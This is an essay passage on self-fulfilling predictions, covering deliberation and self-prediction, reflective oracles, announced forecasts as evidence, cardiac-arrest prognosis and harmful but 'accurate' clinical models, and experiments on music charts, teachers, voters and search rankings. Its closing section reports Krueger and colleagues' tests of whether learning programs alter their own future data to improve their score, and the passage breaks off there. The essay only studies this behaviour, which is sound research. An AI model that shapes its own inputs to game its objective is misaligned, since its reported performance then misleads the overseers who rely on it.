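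James's climber is less clearly right to be confident if confidence helps less. Suppose the chance of success is 30% for a climber with no confidence and 70% for one who is certain, so that f(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x. The only self-consistent belief is now 50%, which also has the lowest expected squared error. Full confidence still gives the climber the best chance of surviving, but it no longer makes itself true, because he would be certain of success while having a 30% chance of failing. Being overconfident may still be worth it to raise his chance from 50% to 70%.

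The overconfidence could also harm the climber if he could choose not to jump. If he could wait for a rescue party, he would need to know that his chance of making the jump is at most 70%. James's argument is therefore strongest when the person has to act anyway and the belief affects only how well the action goes.

### Predicting a choice while making it

Bob is uncertain whether his jump will succeed. A person can also be uncertain about what they will choose. Suppose a diner is deciding between red and white wine. Philosophers disagree about whether she can believe that she is 70% likely to choose red while she is still making up her mind. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that she should not assign a probability to either option, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek argued that she can.

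Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, bases his argument on a bet. Applied to the diner, it has seven steps.

1. The diner can choose either wine, and she prefers red.
2. A bookmaker offers her a bet that pays £10 if she chooses red. She can now combine either wine with taking or refusing the bet, so she has four options.
3. At any price below £10, her best option is to take the bet and order red, because she then gets the wine she prefers and a profit as well.
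4. Her fair price for the bet is therefore £10, which is a betting rate of 100%.
5. If her degree of belief equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will choose red.
6. To be choosing between two options, she must regard both as possible. If she is certain that she will choose red, white is not really an option for her.
7. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only options anybody ever has are the best ones, and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

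Levi rejects the conclusion in step 7 and therefore the assumption that the diner has probabilities for her options. He does not claim that such probabilities are contradictory. Someone could keep them by accepting step 7 or by separating degrees of belief from betting rates.

Wlodek Rabinowicz had already criticised this argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). A diner's willingness to take the bet together with red wine doesn't show that she would take the bet by itself, because she might refuse it at a high price if she has any doubt that she will order red. Levi replies that "take the bet and order red" is one of her options, so she can be sure that she will do it if she chooses it. If she can't be sure of this, she isn't in control of what she orders and is predicting her behaviour like a bystander.

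Levi's reply defends step 3, but step 5 is weaker. Suppose the diner would switch from red to white for more than £2. If the bookmaker had instead offered a bet that pays £10 if she chooses white, she would have paid up to £8 for it and then ordered white. Her betting rates are 100% for red and 80% for white, which add up to 180%, so they can't both be probabilities. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn and Levi conclude from the way such bets work that it makes no sense to have a betting rate for one's own options. Joyce instead concludes that betting rates are a poor measure of belief here. His reply is persuasive, because the bet changes the event whose probability it is supposed to measure, as an announced forecast can.

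Spohn and Levi have a second argument that doesn't depend on bets. To decide whether to order red, the diner needs to know how much she would enjoy it. She doesn't need to know the probability that she will order it. Levi calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Joyce agrees that they don't help justify a choice, but thinks that people could not be free agents without beliefs about what they will do.

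Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), suggests further uses for these probabilities and argues that we would lose a lot by giving them up. In his example, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife's worrying either. Onlookers may still assign probabilities to both, although he usually knows more about his own intentions than they do.

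Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler committed the murder. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking about it. During that time it would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, but she hasn't yet arrived at a new number. Constable Plod hasn't seen the evidence, so he still has a number. Liu and Price think that a person who is deliberating is in a similar position to Miss Marple, since she is updating her view of what she will do.

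The comparison answers the complaint that a missing probability would be a disaster, but it doesn't show that the probability has to be missing. Liu and Price acknowledge that one could describe Marple as keeping her 75% while marking it as under review, and they think much of the dispute is about which states should be called "credences", the philosophers' term for degrees of belief. If the diner thought this afternoon that she was equally likely to order either wine, she can still use that estimate at the table, for example to guess what the meal will cost, but not as a reason to order one wine or the other.

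Whether people have probabilities for their own choices while deliberating matters in game theory. Robert Aumann argued that rational players will reach what he called a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following a recommendation that may be linked to the other players' recommendations. His argument assumes that all the players start from the same probabilities for everyone's choices, including their own. Levi points out that this argument fails if people have no probabilities for their own choices while they are deliberating.

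David Velleman has proposed that the diner predicts her choice by making it. He holds that an intention is a belief that helps to make itself true. People want to understand what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect themselves to do. If the diner comes to believe that she will order red, she probably will, and the same is true of white. Before she decides, her evidence doesn't settle which belief is true, and she can adopt either without being mistaken. Both beliefs are fixed points, and she is free to choose the one she likes better.

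This view explains how a decision can give someone knowledge of the future without prior evidence. The main objection is that people often intend to do things they don't expect to do. In an example from Michael Bratman, a man intends to stop at a bookshop while cycling home, but he knows he is absent-minded and may ride past it. A defender of Velleman could say the cyclist at least believes he will stop if he remembers. But if he forgets one time in five, the belief that he will certainly stop is not self-consistent, however firmly he intends to stop.

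### A machine that does the opposite

Unlike the diner, someone who wanted to prove predictions wrong could defeat any definite prediction she heard by doing the opposite. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent will sometimes be unpredictable even to someone who has full information about her and her situation, and even if her way of deciding involves no chance. The person who defies predictions is a simple example. An onlooker could still predict her correctly by keeping the prediction secret, but an agent can't hide a prediction from itself.

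The same problem arises for computer programs. Suppose a program M calculates whether it will output 0 or 1, then outputs the other. No correct calculation is possible. If M simulates itself to find the answer, it never finishes, because of the regress of copies that Maxwell described.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with a two-player version of this problem. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that use no randomness and can read each other's code. If the first will play heads and the second can predict this, the second will play tails. But if the first can predict that, it will play tails instead of heads, so they can't both predict each other correctly.

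Their solution uses an oracle in the sense of computability theory, which is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" Program M may itself consult the oracle. An oracle is reflective if its answers follow three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
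- If the probability is less than p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of yes.

Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 50%, and then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below 50%, M would output 1 with probability above 50%, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making r equal to 1. If r were above 50%, M would output 1 with probability below 50%, so the oracle would have to answer no every time, making r equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 50%. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

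Randomising has in effect turned Promotion\* into Promotion. The response function jumped when its input was a yes-or-no answer, but it slopes smoothly down and has a fixed point now that its input is the chance of a yes. The oracle can correctly predict the odds of each output, but not what M will output on a particular run, because M always does the opposite of the answer it has just received.

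The table shows how the same rules work for four simple programs.

| What the program does | Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks if its chance of outputting 1 is above 50%, then does the opposite | 50% | 50% |
| Asks if its chance is above 70%, then does the opposite | 30% | 70% |
| Asks twice if its chance is above 50%, and outputs 0 only after two yeses | 71% | 50% |
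| Asks if its chance is above 50%, then does as predicted | 0%, 50% or 100% | 0%, 50% or 100% |

The second program behaves differently from the first only because its query is different, so the odds need not be even. The third program is an attempt to defeat the oracle by querying it twice. The two answers are independent, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r², which equals 50% when r is about 71%.

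Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists for all such questions at once. They also give a simpler proof, using a game, for a finite list of questions about programs that consult the oracle a limited number of times. Each question has a player who chooses between 1 and 0. The expected reward for choosing 1 is the probability that the program outputs 1, and the reward for choosing 0 is p, the threshold in the question. The player therefore chooses 1 when the probability is above p, chooses 0 when it is below p, and may randomise when the two are equal. The oracle follows the same rules. Extra players copy the main players' choices so that a program can ask the same question several times and get independent answers. Every such game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own, and this equilibrium gives the oracle's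 answers.

The connection with games also works in the other direction. An agent with two possible actions can use a single question to find out which has the higher expected utility. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

where u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks whether the program's overall probability of outputting 1 is above one half. The answer tells the agent which action to take. The program can include other agents who use the same oracle, and it needs no special rules for them. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents who choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's random answers make each player choose heads half the time.

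This result makes mutual prediction consistent, but it doesn't determine what the agents will do when a game has several equilibria. For every Nash equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. The same problem arises with only one agent, as the last program in the table shows. That program does whatever the oracle predicts, so the oracle is correct whether it always answers yes or always answers no, and consistency doesn't determine the outcome, as in Leap.

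The existence proof also doesn't show how a real agent could get such an oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that get closer and closer to the oracle's answers, though it may never be able to tell how close they are. Other reflective oracles can't be computed even in this sense. The paper also points out that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify.

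That assumption matters when two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must swerve to their own left or right. They pass safely if both go left or both go right. If one driver's oracle predicts that both will go left and the other's predicts that both will go right, each driver follows a different prediction and they collide. Either oracle would have been correct if both drivers had used it.

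## Why a correct prediction does not show that a test went well

If all the drivers on the narrow road used the same oracle, its perfect record would not be evidence that it had any information about them. People usually test a forecaster by comparing the forecasts with what happened, which works well for comets because forecasts don't affect them. But when people act on forecasts, the forecasts may come true because of their influence rather than the forecaster's knowledge.

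### When success is no evidence

Suppose a bank has an 80% chance of failing this year according to an economist's theory and a 10% chance according to a rival theory, and the two theories seem equally likely before the test. The economist seals the prediction in an envelope, and the bank fails. Because the failure was eight times as likely under the economist's theory, the probability of that theory should rise from 50% to 8/9, or about 89%.

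If the economist publishes the prediction instead, depositors panic, and failure becomes 90% likely whichever theory is right. Let O be the bank's failure, D the announcement, and H and G the two theories. The odds on H after the failure are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio,

Pr(O | H, D) / Pr(O | G, D) = 0.9 / 0.9 = 1.

The probability of the economist's theory therefore stays at 50%. It would also stay at 50% if the bank survived, since survival had a 10% chance under both theories. Even after 100 such announcements, with about 90 banks failing as predicted, the economist would know no more about which theory is right.

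A correct prediction doesn't favor either theory whenever announcing it makes the event equally likely under both. Kopec proves this for announcements that make the event certain, but the bank example shows that certainty isn't necessary. In other cases, an announcement can weaken, strengthen or reverse the evidence, as Kopec shows with an election in which three voters choose between two candidates.

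Each voter would normally decide by tossing a fair coin. An analyst has a theory that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. The table shows the chance that X wins under different reactions to the prediction. The last column is based on an assumed 50% probability, before the election, that the theory is true.

| How the voters react | Chance that X wins if the theory is true | Chance that X wins if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the theory after X wins |
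|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't hear the prediction | 75% | 25% | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X, and the others toss coins | 100% | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| A votes first, and B and C vote for X only if A has voted for Y, otherwise tossing coins | 75% | 100% | 0.75 | 43% |
| A votes first, and B and C vote for X if A has, otherwise tossing coins | 100% | 25% | 4 | 80% |

Announcing the prediction makes X more likely to win under all three reactions. But in the third row, B and C start supporting X when A stops, so a win is evidence against the theory that predicted it. Kopec admits that these voters are highly unrealistic. Still, the example shows that an analyst who knows only that an announcement helped X can't tell how much to discount the win as evidence. The analyst also needs to know how the announcement changed X's chances under each theory.

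A prediction can also have a large effect without coming true. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, discusses experiments by Marwell and Ames on whether people will contribute money to a shared good. A strong version of economic theory predicts that they will contribute nothing. Most groups contributed 40% to 60% of their money, but economics graduate students contributed only about 20%. If learning the theory made the students more selfish, it changed their behaviour considerably, even though the prediction of zero was wrong. Lowe objects that Kopec's definition would count this as an extremely weak effect, because a total of exactly zero remained almost impossible.

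People disagree about whether economics courses make people selfish or selfish people choose economics. To settle this from the students' contributions, we would need to estimate what the same students would have given if they had studied something else.

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Doctors face this problem with patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King, van Putten and colleagues, 2022) describes a 62-year-old patient, Hans, whose tests suggest severe brain damage. His doctors expect him never to regain consciousness, or to do so only with an extremely poor quality of life. They and his family decide to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

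Suppose a test marks 100 patients as beyond recovery, although 10 of them would recover with continued support. If doctors withdraw support from all 100 patients, all of the patients die, and the test appears to have made no mistakes. A test that was wrong about 50 of the 100 would have the same perfect record.

Now suppose doctors continue supporting 20 of the first 100 patients, and these 20 are similar to the rest. About two recover. The test seems to have been wrong for 2% of all 100 patients, but the correct error rate is the 10% found among the 20 who stayed on support. Researchers can therefore learn about the test from such patients without asking doctors to keep anyone alive for the sake of an experiment. But patients who stay on support may differ from the others.

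*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach at eight German hospitals. Between 2014 and 2017, the researchers enrolled adults who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. They excluded 39 patients whose doctors withdrew life support within four weeks, and lost contact with nine others. Of the remaining 101 patients, 33 had a good outcome after a year, and 68 had died or were seriously disabled.

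The study examined four signs of severe brain damage. The table shows how often each sign indicated a poor outcome among patients who later did well, based on the latest available reading in each period.

| Sign | False alarms by day 7 | False alarms by day 14 | Share of poor outcomes identified by day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 | 25% |
| Highly abnormal electrical activity in the brain (EEG) | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 | 44% |
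| No response in the brain's cortex to stimulation of a nerve in the arm | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| Very high blood levels of a protein that indicates nerve damage | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 | 10% |

Two or more signs together were more reliable than one. In the first week, 15 patients had at least two signs, and one of them later did well. By the second week, that patient had none of the four signs. None of the 16 patients who had at least two signs in the second week did well. Goetze and colleagues report that a South Korean and an Italian study also found no false alarms for the recommended pairs of signs, in settings where withdrawal had little or no influence on the results.

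These results make it unlikely that combined tests are usually wrong, but zero recoveries among 16 patients is still compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 20%. Doctors and families also knew the test results, which may have affected later care. The study did not systematically record why patients died or whether doctors limited their treatment after the first four weeks.

Goetze and colleagues also found that the patients they had excluded had test results as bad as, or worse than, those of patients who did poorly on continued support. A statistical model fitted to the patients who stayed on support predicted at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data. This is evidence that support was not widely withdrawn from patients who would have recovered. But it assumes that the same test results imply the same chance of recovery in both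 groups, which the excluded patients' deaths can't confirm.

The smaller pieces of evidence are mixed. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports on patients who stayed on support despite poor test results and left hospital still unconscious. None made an unexpected late recovery. However, *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was uncertain. The reliability of combined tests in the second week does not justify those early decisions.

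### Asking experts what would have happened

Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients treated at one centre in Pittsburgh. The natural outcome was uncertain for 1,431 of them. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included the second group because doctors might have limited those patients' treatment too.

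Thirty-eight experts reviewed the cases in groups of three or four. Each independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | All the experts thought it was this high |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
| At least 5% | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
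| At least 10% | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

The 64% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts a patient even if only one expert saw a 1% chance. The typical estimate was below 1%. The disagreements are more troubling, because in 48% of cases experts looking at the same patient fell on different sides of the 1% threshold.

None of this shows how many patients would have recovered. The experts knew the patients had died, and they had presumably learned to judge such cases partly from earlier patients whose doctors had withdrawn support. If that experience made them too pessimistic, they would have underestimated these patients' chances of recovery.

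The false-alarm rate also depends on when patients are tested. In Pittsburgh, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest. In the German study, the false alarms were concentrated in the first week, and using patients' first readings instead of their latest ones raised the reflex test's false-alarm rate from 3% to 18%. The lowest rates therefore came from readings taken too late to inform many decisions like those in Pittsburgh.

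Some newer trials delay the decision to withdraw life support. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the 2025 protocol for a trial of treatments after cardiac arrest, forbids doctors to withdraw it because they expect a poor outcome until a formal assessment has been done, after at least 72 hours. The assessing doctor doesn't know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. Blinding the assessor keeps knowledge of the treatment from biasing the prognosis, but the prognosis can still influence whether the patient dies, because the treating doctors may act on it.

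### Accurate models that harm patients

A prognosis can make itself look accurate even when it doesn't lead to certain death. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months, and reserves treatment for those with the best chances. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse chances, so they lose the treatment. But they are the ones who needed it, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

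Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. At first, everyone gets radiotherapy. The model correctly predicts 70% survival for the slow group and 50% for the fast group. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
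| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients correctly. AUC, a common measure of it, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Here the AUC rises because 20 more patients die in the group that the model had ranked lower.

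An improved score can also indicate benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when it indicates harm, for a simple setting with two groups of patients where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Policy before the model | Patients treated under the model | If discrimination improves | If discrimination worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Those predicted to do well | Harm | Benefit |
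| Treat no one | Those predicted to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Those predicted to do badly | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Those predicted to do badly | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes cases where a model helps prevent what it predicts. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks in 10% of one group and 30% of another, and a drug then lowers the rate in the second group to 20%. The AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by this score might stop using it, even though the score fell because heart attacks were prevented.

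Calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies, would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before its introduction stays calibrated afterwards only if, for each group, doctors keep the same treatment policy or the treatment has no effect. In their setting, perfectly unchanged calibration therefore means that the model neither helped nor harmed patients through treatment.

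A loss of calibration doesn't show whether a model is harming or helping patients, since the heart-attack model would lose calibration too. A hospital might also respond to the loss badly. If it updates the radiotherapy model to predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, doctors will continue to withhold treatment, and 30% of those patients will survive. The prediction is then self-consistent, and both accuracy checks look good. There are still 20 extra deaths in every 100 patients, but the hospital's new data no longer include the treated patients needed to detect them.

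The proofs cover only the simple setting, and the study used no patient data. In simulations, however, harmful models with improved scores appeared even when treatment effects were not extreme, and the AUC of some of these models rose by more than 0.1. Doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. This use isn't evidence that the scores cause harm, but their accuracy can't rule it out.

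### Whether harmless predictions matter

Mayli Mertens's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* argues that self-fulfilling predictions matter even when the outcome would have been the same without them, though most people object to them because of their results. She calls a prediction transformative if it brings about an outcome that would not otherwise have happened, and operative if it brings about one that would have happened anyway. If doctors act on a poor prognosis and withdraw support from a patient who could never have recovered, the prognosis leads to his death, even though he would have had a poor outcome anyway. Mertens compares this with a boxer whose heart is about to fail when a blow kills him. The blow is still the cause of his death.

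An operative prediction isn't self-fulfilling by the definition used so far, because the event would have been no less likely without it. Mertens includes it because doctors usually can't tell the two types apart afterwards. Even if every withdrawal of treatment so far has been harmless, acting on the prognosis removes the evidence that would show this.

The loss matters for later patients. Suppose a test identifies only hopeless cases among the elderly, and doctors then begin using it on younger patients, some of whom could recover despite a bad result. If doctors withdraw support after every bad result, those patients will die too, and the test's record will remain perfect. Doctors will trust the test because of the early cases, where it did no harm, and will have no way to notice when it stops working.

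Mertens overstates the problem when she says that such predictions make it impossible to tell successes from failures. Doctors don't act on every poor prognosis, and the exceptions in the German study provided some evidence. Her argument also doesn't imply that doctors should have kept Hans alive to check their prognosis. She and her co-authors accept that withdrawing support can be highly reasonable. But it would be a mistake to count his death as evidence that the test works.

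King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that the main problem with self-fulfilling predictions is that people often treat something as outside their control when their own use of the prediction affects it. For example, a lender treats a borrower's risk of default as a fact to discover, but a bad credit score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes default more likely. Nobody takes responsibility for the result, because the scoring company says it only made a prediction and the lender says it only relied on one.

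King and Mertens illustrate the hidden errors with police captains who receive predictions of where crime will be high. A software fault makes the predictions random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime because more of them are there to see it, so the predictions seem to work. A second captain changes which officers patrol the areas but not how many, and soon notices that the predictions are useless. A third sends officers away from the predicted areas, so the police record less crime there, and she too notices that something is wrong.

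The first captain may now trust the predictions more and rely on them more. If the data scientists add her crime figures to their training data, the model will also learn from the distortion. King and Mertens therefore see false confidence as a problem in itself, even if nobody made a mistake at the start. Hans's doctors knew that a poor prognosis could lead to withdrawal, and they did not want a poor outcome. They would make a mistake only if his death made them more confident in the test.

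This account explains why accuracy is a poor justification for a self-fulfilling prediction, but it doesn't determine which ones are acceptable. If a prediction that a pupil will succeed leads a teacher to set harder work, and the pupil learns more as a result, the outcome also conceals any error in the prediction. Most people would still prefer that prediction to a credit score that pushes a borrower into default. Judging either one requires knowing what effect it had and whether that effect was good.

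### Measuring the difference and its value

The second police captain, unlike the first, had a record of crime in places where the prediction had not changed the number of patrols. A hospital testing the radiotherapy model likewise needs data on the survival of similar patients whose doctors don't use it. It can start with survival data from before the model was introduced, but treatments and patients may have changed since then. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend randomly choosing which caregivers can see the predictions, then comparing all their patients' outcomes.

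The comparison must use an outcome that matters to the people affected. Recorded crime was a bad choice for the captains because patrols changed the records and possibly also the amount of crime. The choice is harder in medicine. Elmer and colleagues counted leaving hospital conscious but dependent on others as a good outcome, because most such patients improve later. Goetze and colleagues grouped survivors who had serious disabilities after a year with the dead. Their main results would therefore not show a change from death to severe disability, which a patient might regard as either a rescue or a harm.

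In the bank-run example, the correct forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same expected quadratic score, so a tester who records only accuracy will rate them equally. But suppose the chance of a run would be 30% without any forecast. The 10% forecast lowers that chance by 20 percentage points, while the 90% forecast raises it by 60. A tester who measures the chance without a forecast can see how much each forecast changed it, but must also judge that a run is bad before preferring the forecast that makes a run less likely.

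## Experiments already run at low stakes

Researchers have measured the effects of predictions on music fans, schoolteachers, voters and people searching the web, and have run related tests on computer programs. In each case, a false prediction could do little damage. The features that made these experiments safe also limit what they can show about a forecast that millions of people trust.

### False popularity in a music market

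In *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts describe a website where 14,341 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download them. Only some participants could see what earlier ones had chosen. When earlier choices had more influence on later ones, the gap between hits and flops was wider and hits were harder to predict, though the best songs still rarely did badly.

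Those popularity figures were true, but Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false ones would come true. In a market with 12,207 participants, they let a download chart form, then reversed its order for some visitors, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. Visitors' own downloads then changed the chart, so a false lead could either shrink or become real.

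For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered from being placed at the bottom, so the upside-down chart was only partly self-fulfilling. According to *Leading the Herd Astray*, the false chart also led visitors to download fewer songs overall and made a song's popularity a poorer guide to its appeal.

The experiment was safe because the bands were unknown, the market was separate from the real charts, and a misled visitor lost only a few minutes. But visitors who doubted the chart could play a song and judge it themselves, which is probably how the best songs recovered, and depositors can't check a bank's loans that easily. Salganik and Watts tested only one distortion, a very large one, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with a slightly wrong chart.

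People can react strongly to a forecast without making it true. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017), 40 people played 180 rounds of a game in which they pumped up a balloon for real money and risked bursting it. Between rounds, they read forecasts that the odds might get better or worse. The odds never changed, so the forecasts stayed false, but they had lasting effects on how much risk the players took and how much they earned.

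### Pupils and voters

The best-known experiment on self-fulfilling predictions took place in a Californian primary school. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told the teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress, but they had actually picked about a fifth of the school's pupils at random. They reported in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) that the named pupils' IQ scores rose by about 12 points over the year, compared with about 8 for the other pupils. Most of the difference came from the two youngest year groups.

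Later reviews found smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 such experiments in 1984 and found an average gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation, or one to two IQ points. The gain was larger when teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less before hearing the prediction, and close to zero when they had known them longer. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded in a 2005 review that the effects are usually small, though perhaps larger for pupils from stigmatised groups. They argued that teachers' expectations match pupils' later results mainly because the expectations are accurate.

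Biggs suggests that the replications may have fallen short because newspapers had widely reported the first experiment, making teachers suspicious when psychologists arrived with a list of exceptionally talented children. He points out that experimental subjects often expect tricks. In one caffeine study, a third of the people who were given a placebo and told so still believed they had taken caffeine. Biggs therefore treats experimental results as a lower bound on the effect of a belief.

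This argument is sound if the question is how a teacher's belief affects a pupil. But the response function describes what happens after an announcement, including announcements that fail because people don't believe them. Raudenbush's finding suggests that teachers who already know a child give less weight to a stranger's forecast. The small effect is therefore the right estimate for a forecaster with no more credibility than a visiting psychologist, and Biggs's lower bound matters for forecasters people trust more. The first result may also have been partly luck, in which case the later experiments didn't underestimate the effect.

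Rosenthal and Jacobson limited the risk by making only favourable predictions. No teacher heard that a child was about to fall behind, so the experiment can't show how much harm an unfavourable prediction does. Researchers have studied that question by following pupils over time, which requires no deception. Biggs cites studies of Michigan schools that used teachers' expectations to explain pupils' later results, after allowing for earlier performance. He finds this evidence convincing, but it depends on whether the researchers measured everything else that affected both the expectation and the result.

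In self-prophecy experiments, people predict their own behavior. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues telephoned students the day before the 1984 American presidential election and asked whether they expected to vote. All of them said yes, and about 87% then voted, compared with about 62% of the students who had not made a prediction. Each group had only about 30 students, so the results were compatible with a true effect anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 40.

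In 2003, Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich reported that they had repeated the experiment with a much larger and more representative sample of voters and found no sign of an effect. The first estimate was most likely much too high. Students in 1984 may also have been unusually easy to influence, since a telephone call reminds people about the election as well as asking for a forecast. Neither study put anyone at much risk, because the researchers told the voters nothing false and most people regard a higher turnout as harmless.

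### The order of search results

When a search engine puts a page at the top of its results, it in effect predicts that most people want that page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how far such a prediction makes itself true. They started from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. The case depended partly on how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down the page.

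Researchers couldn't change Google's ranking, so they built a browser extension that changed what participants saw. After each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it chose an arrangement at random. Some arrangements swapped two of the top three results, and others hid the advertisements or the shopping box. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people used the extension and made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable. Almost all of them were on Google.

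Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when it appeared second, and about 16% when it appeared third. In every arrangement, the result shown first received the most clicks. Checking whether people click the top result most would therefore seem to confirm any of these rankings. But the clicks still carried some information about relevance, because Google's original top result received more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there.

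Searches that normally show a shopping box accounted for 3.2% of the clicks. On these searches, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and shown alongside the box and advertisements, which was more than it lost from either change alone.

*Performative Power* (2022) made an earlier estimate for paid advertisements, using another study's data. It calculated that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first adds 0.0048 clicks per appearance, a 21% increase. The absolute increase is small because people seldom click on advertisements.

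The browser experiment had several safeguards. Participants installed the extension themselves after reading what the study was for, and they could remove it at any time. It never added anything to a page, and it recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited. The changes were also too small for participants to notice. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept them this small because the European Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week, when larger changes made the results noticeably worse.

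Mendler-Dünner and colleagues present their figures as a lower bound on the search engine's influence, because the changes they tested were small. They recruited people they knew or could reach personally, who may not be typical, although the Commission found a similar loss among British users for a drop of two places. The analysis also assumes that the arrangement of results in one search doesn't affect how the person behaves in the next. This is reasonable for occasional swaps, but it leaves out what would happen if everybody saw the changed order for years. A shop that permanently lost half its visitors might close, and its low ranking would then be justified.

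### Learners that change their own data

Experiments on programs can test a predictor's behavior without involving any readers. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two very simple tests of whether a learning program would change its own future data to score better. They called the incentive to change the data hidden if doing so would improve the program's score but the program didn't learn to do it.

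In one test, the program guesses two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in this round and removes all the uncertainty about the other number in the next. If that number's variance is 1, a program that looks ahead will guess just over 0.5, while one that considers only the present round will guess zero.

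The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the program plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

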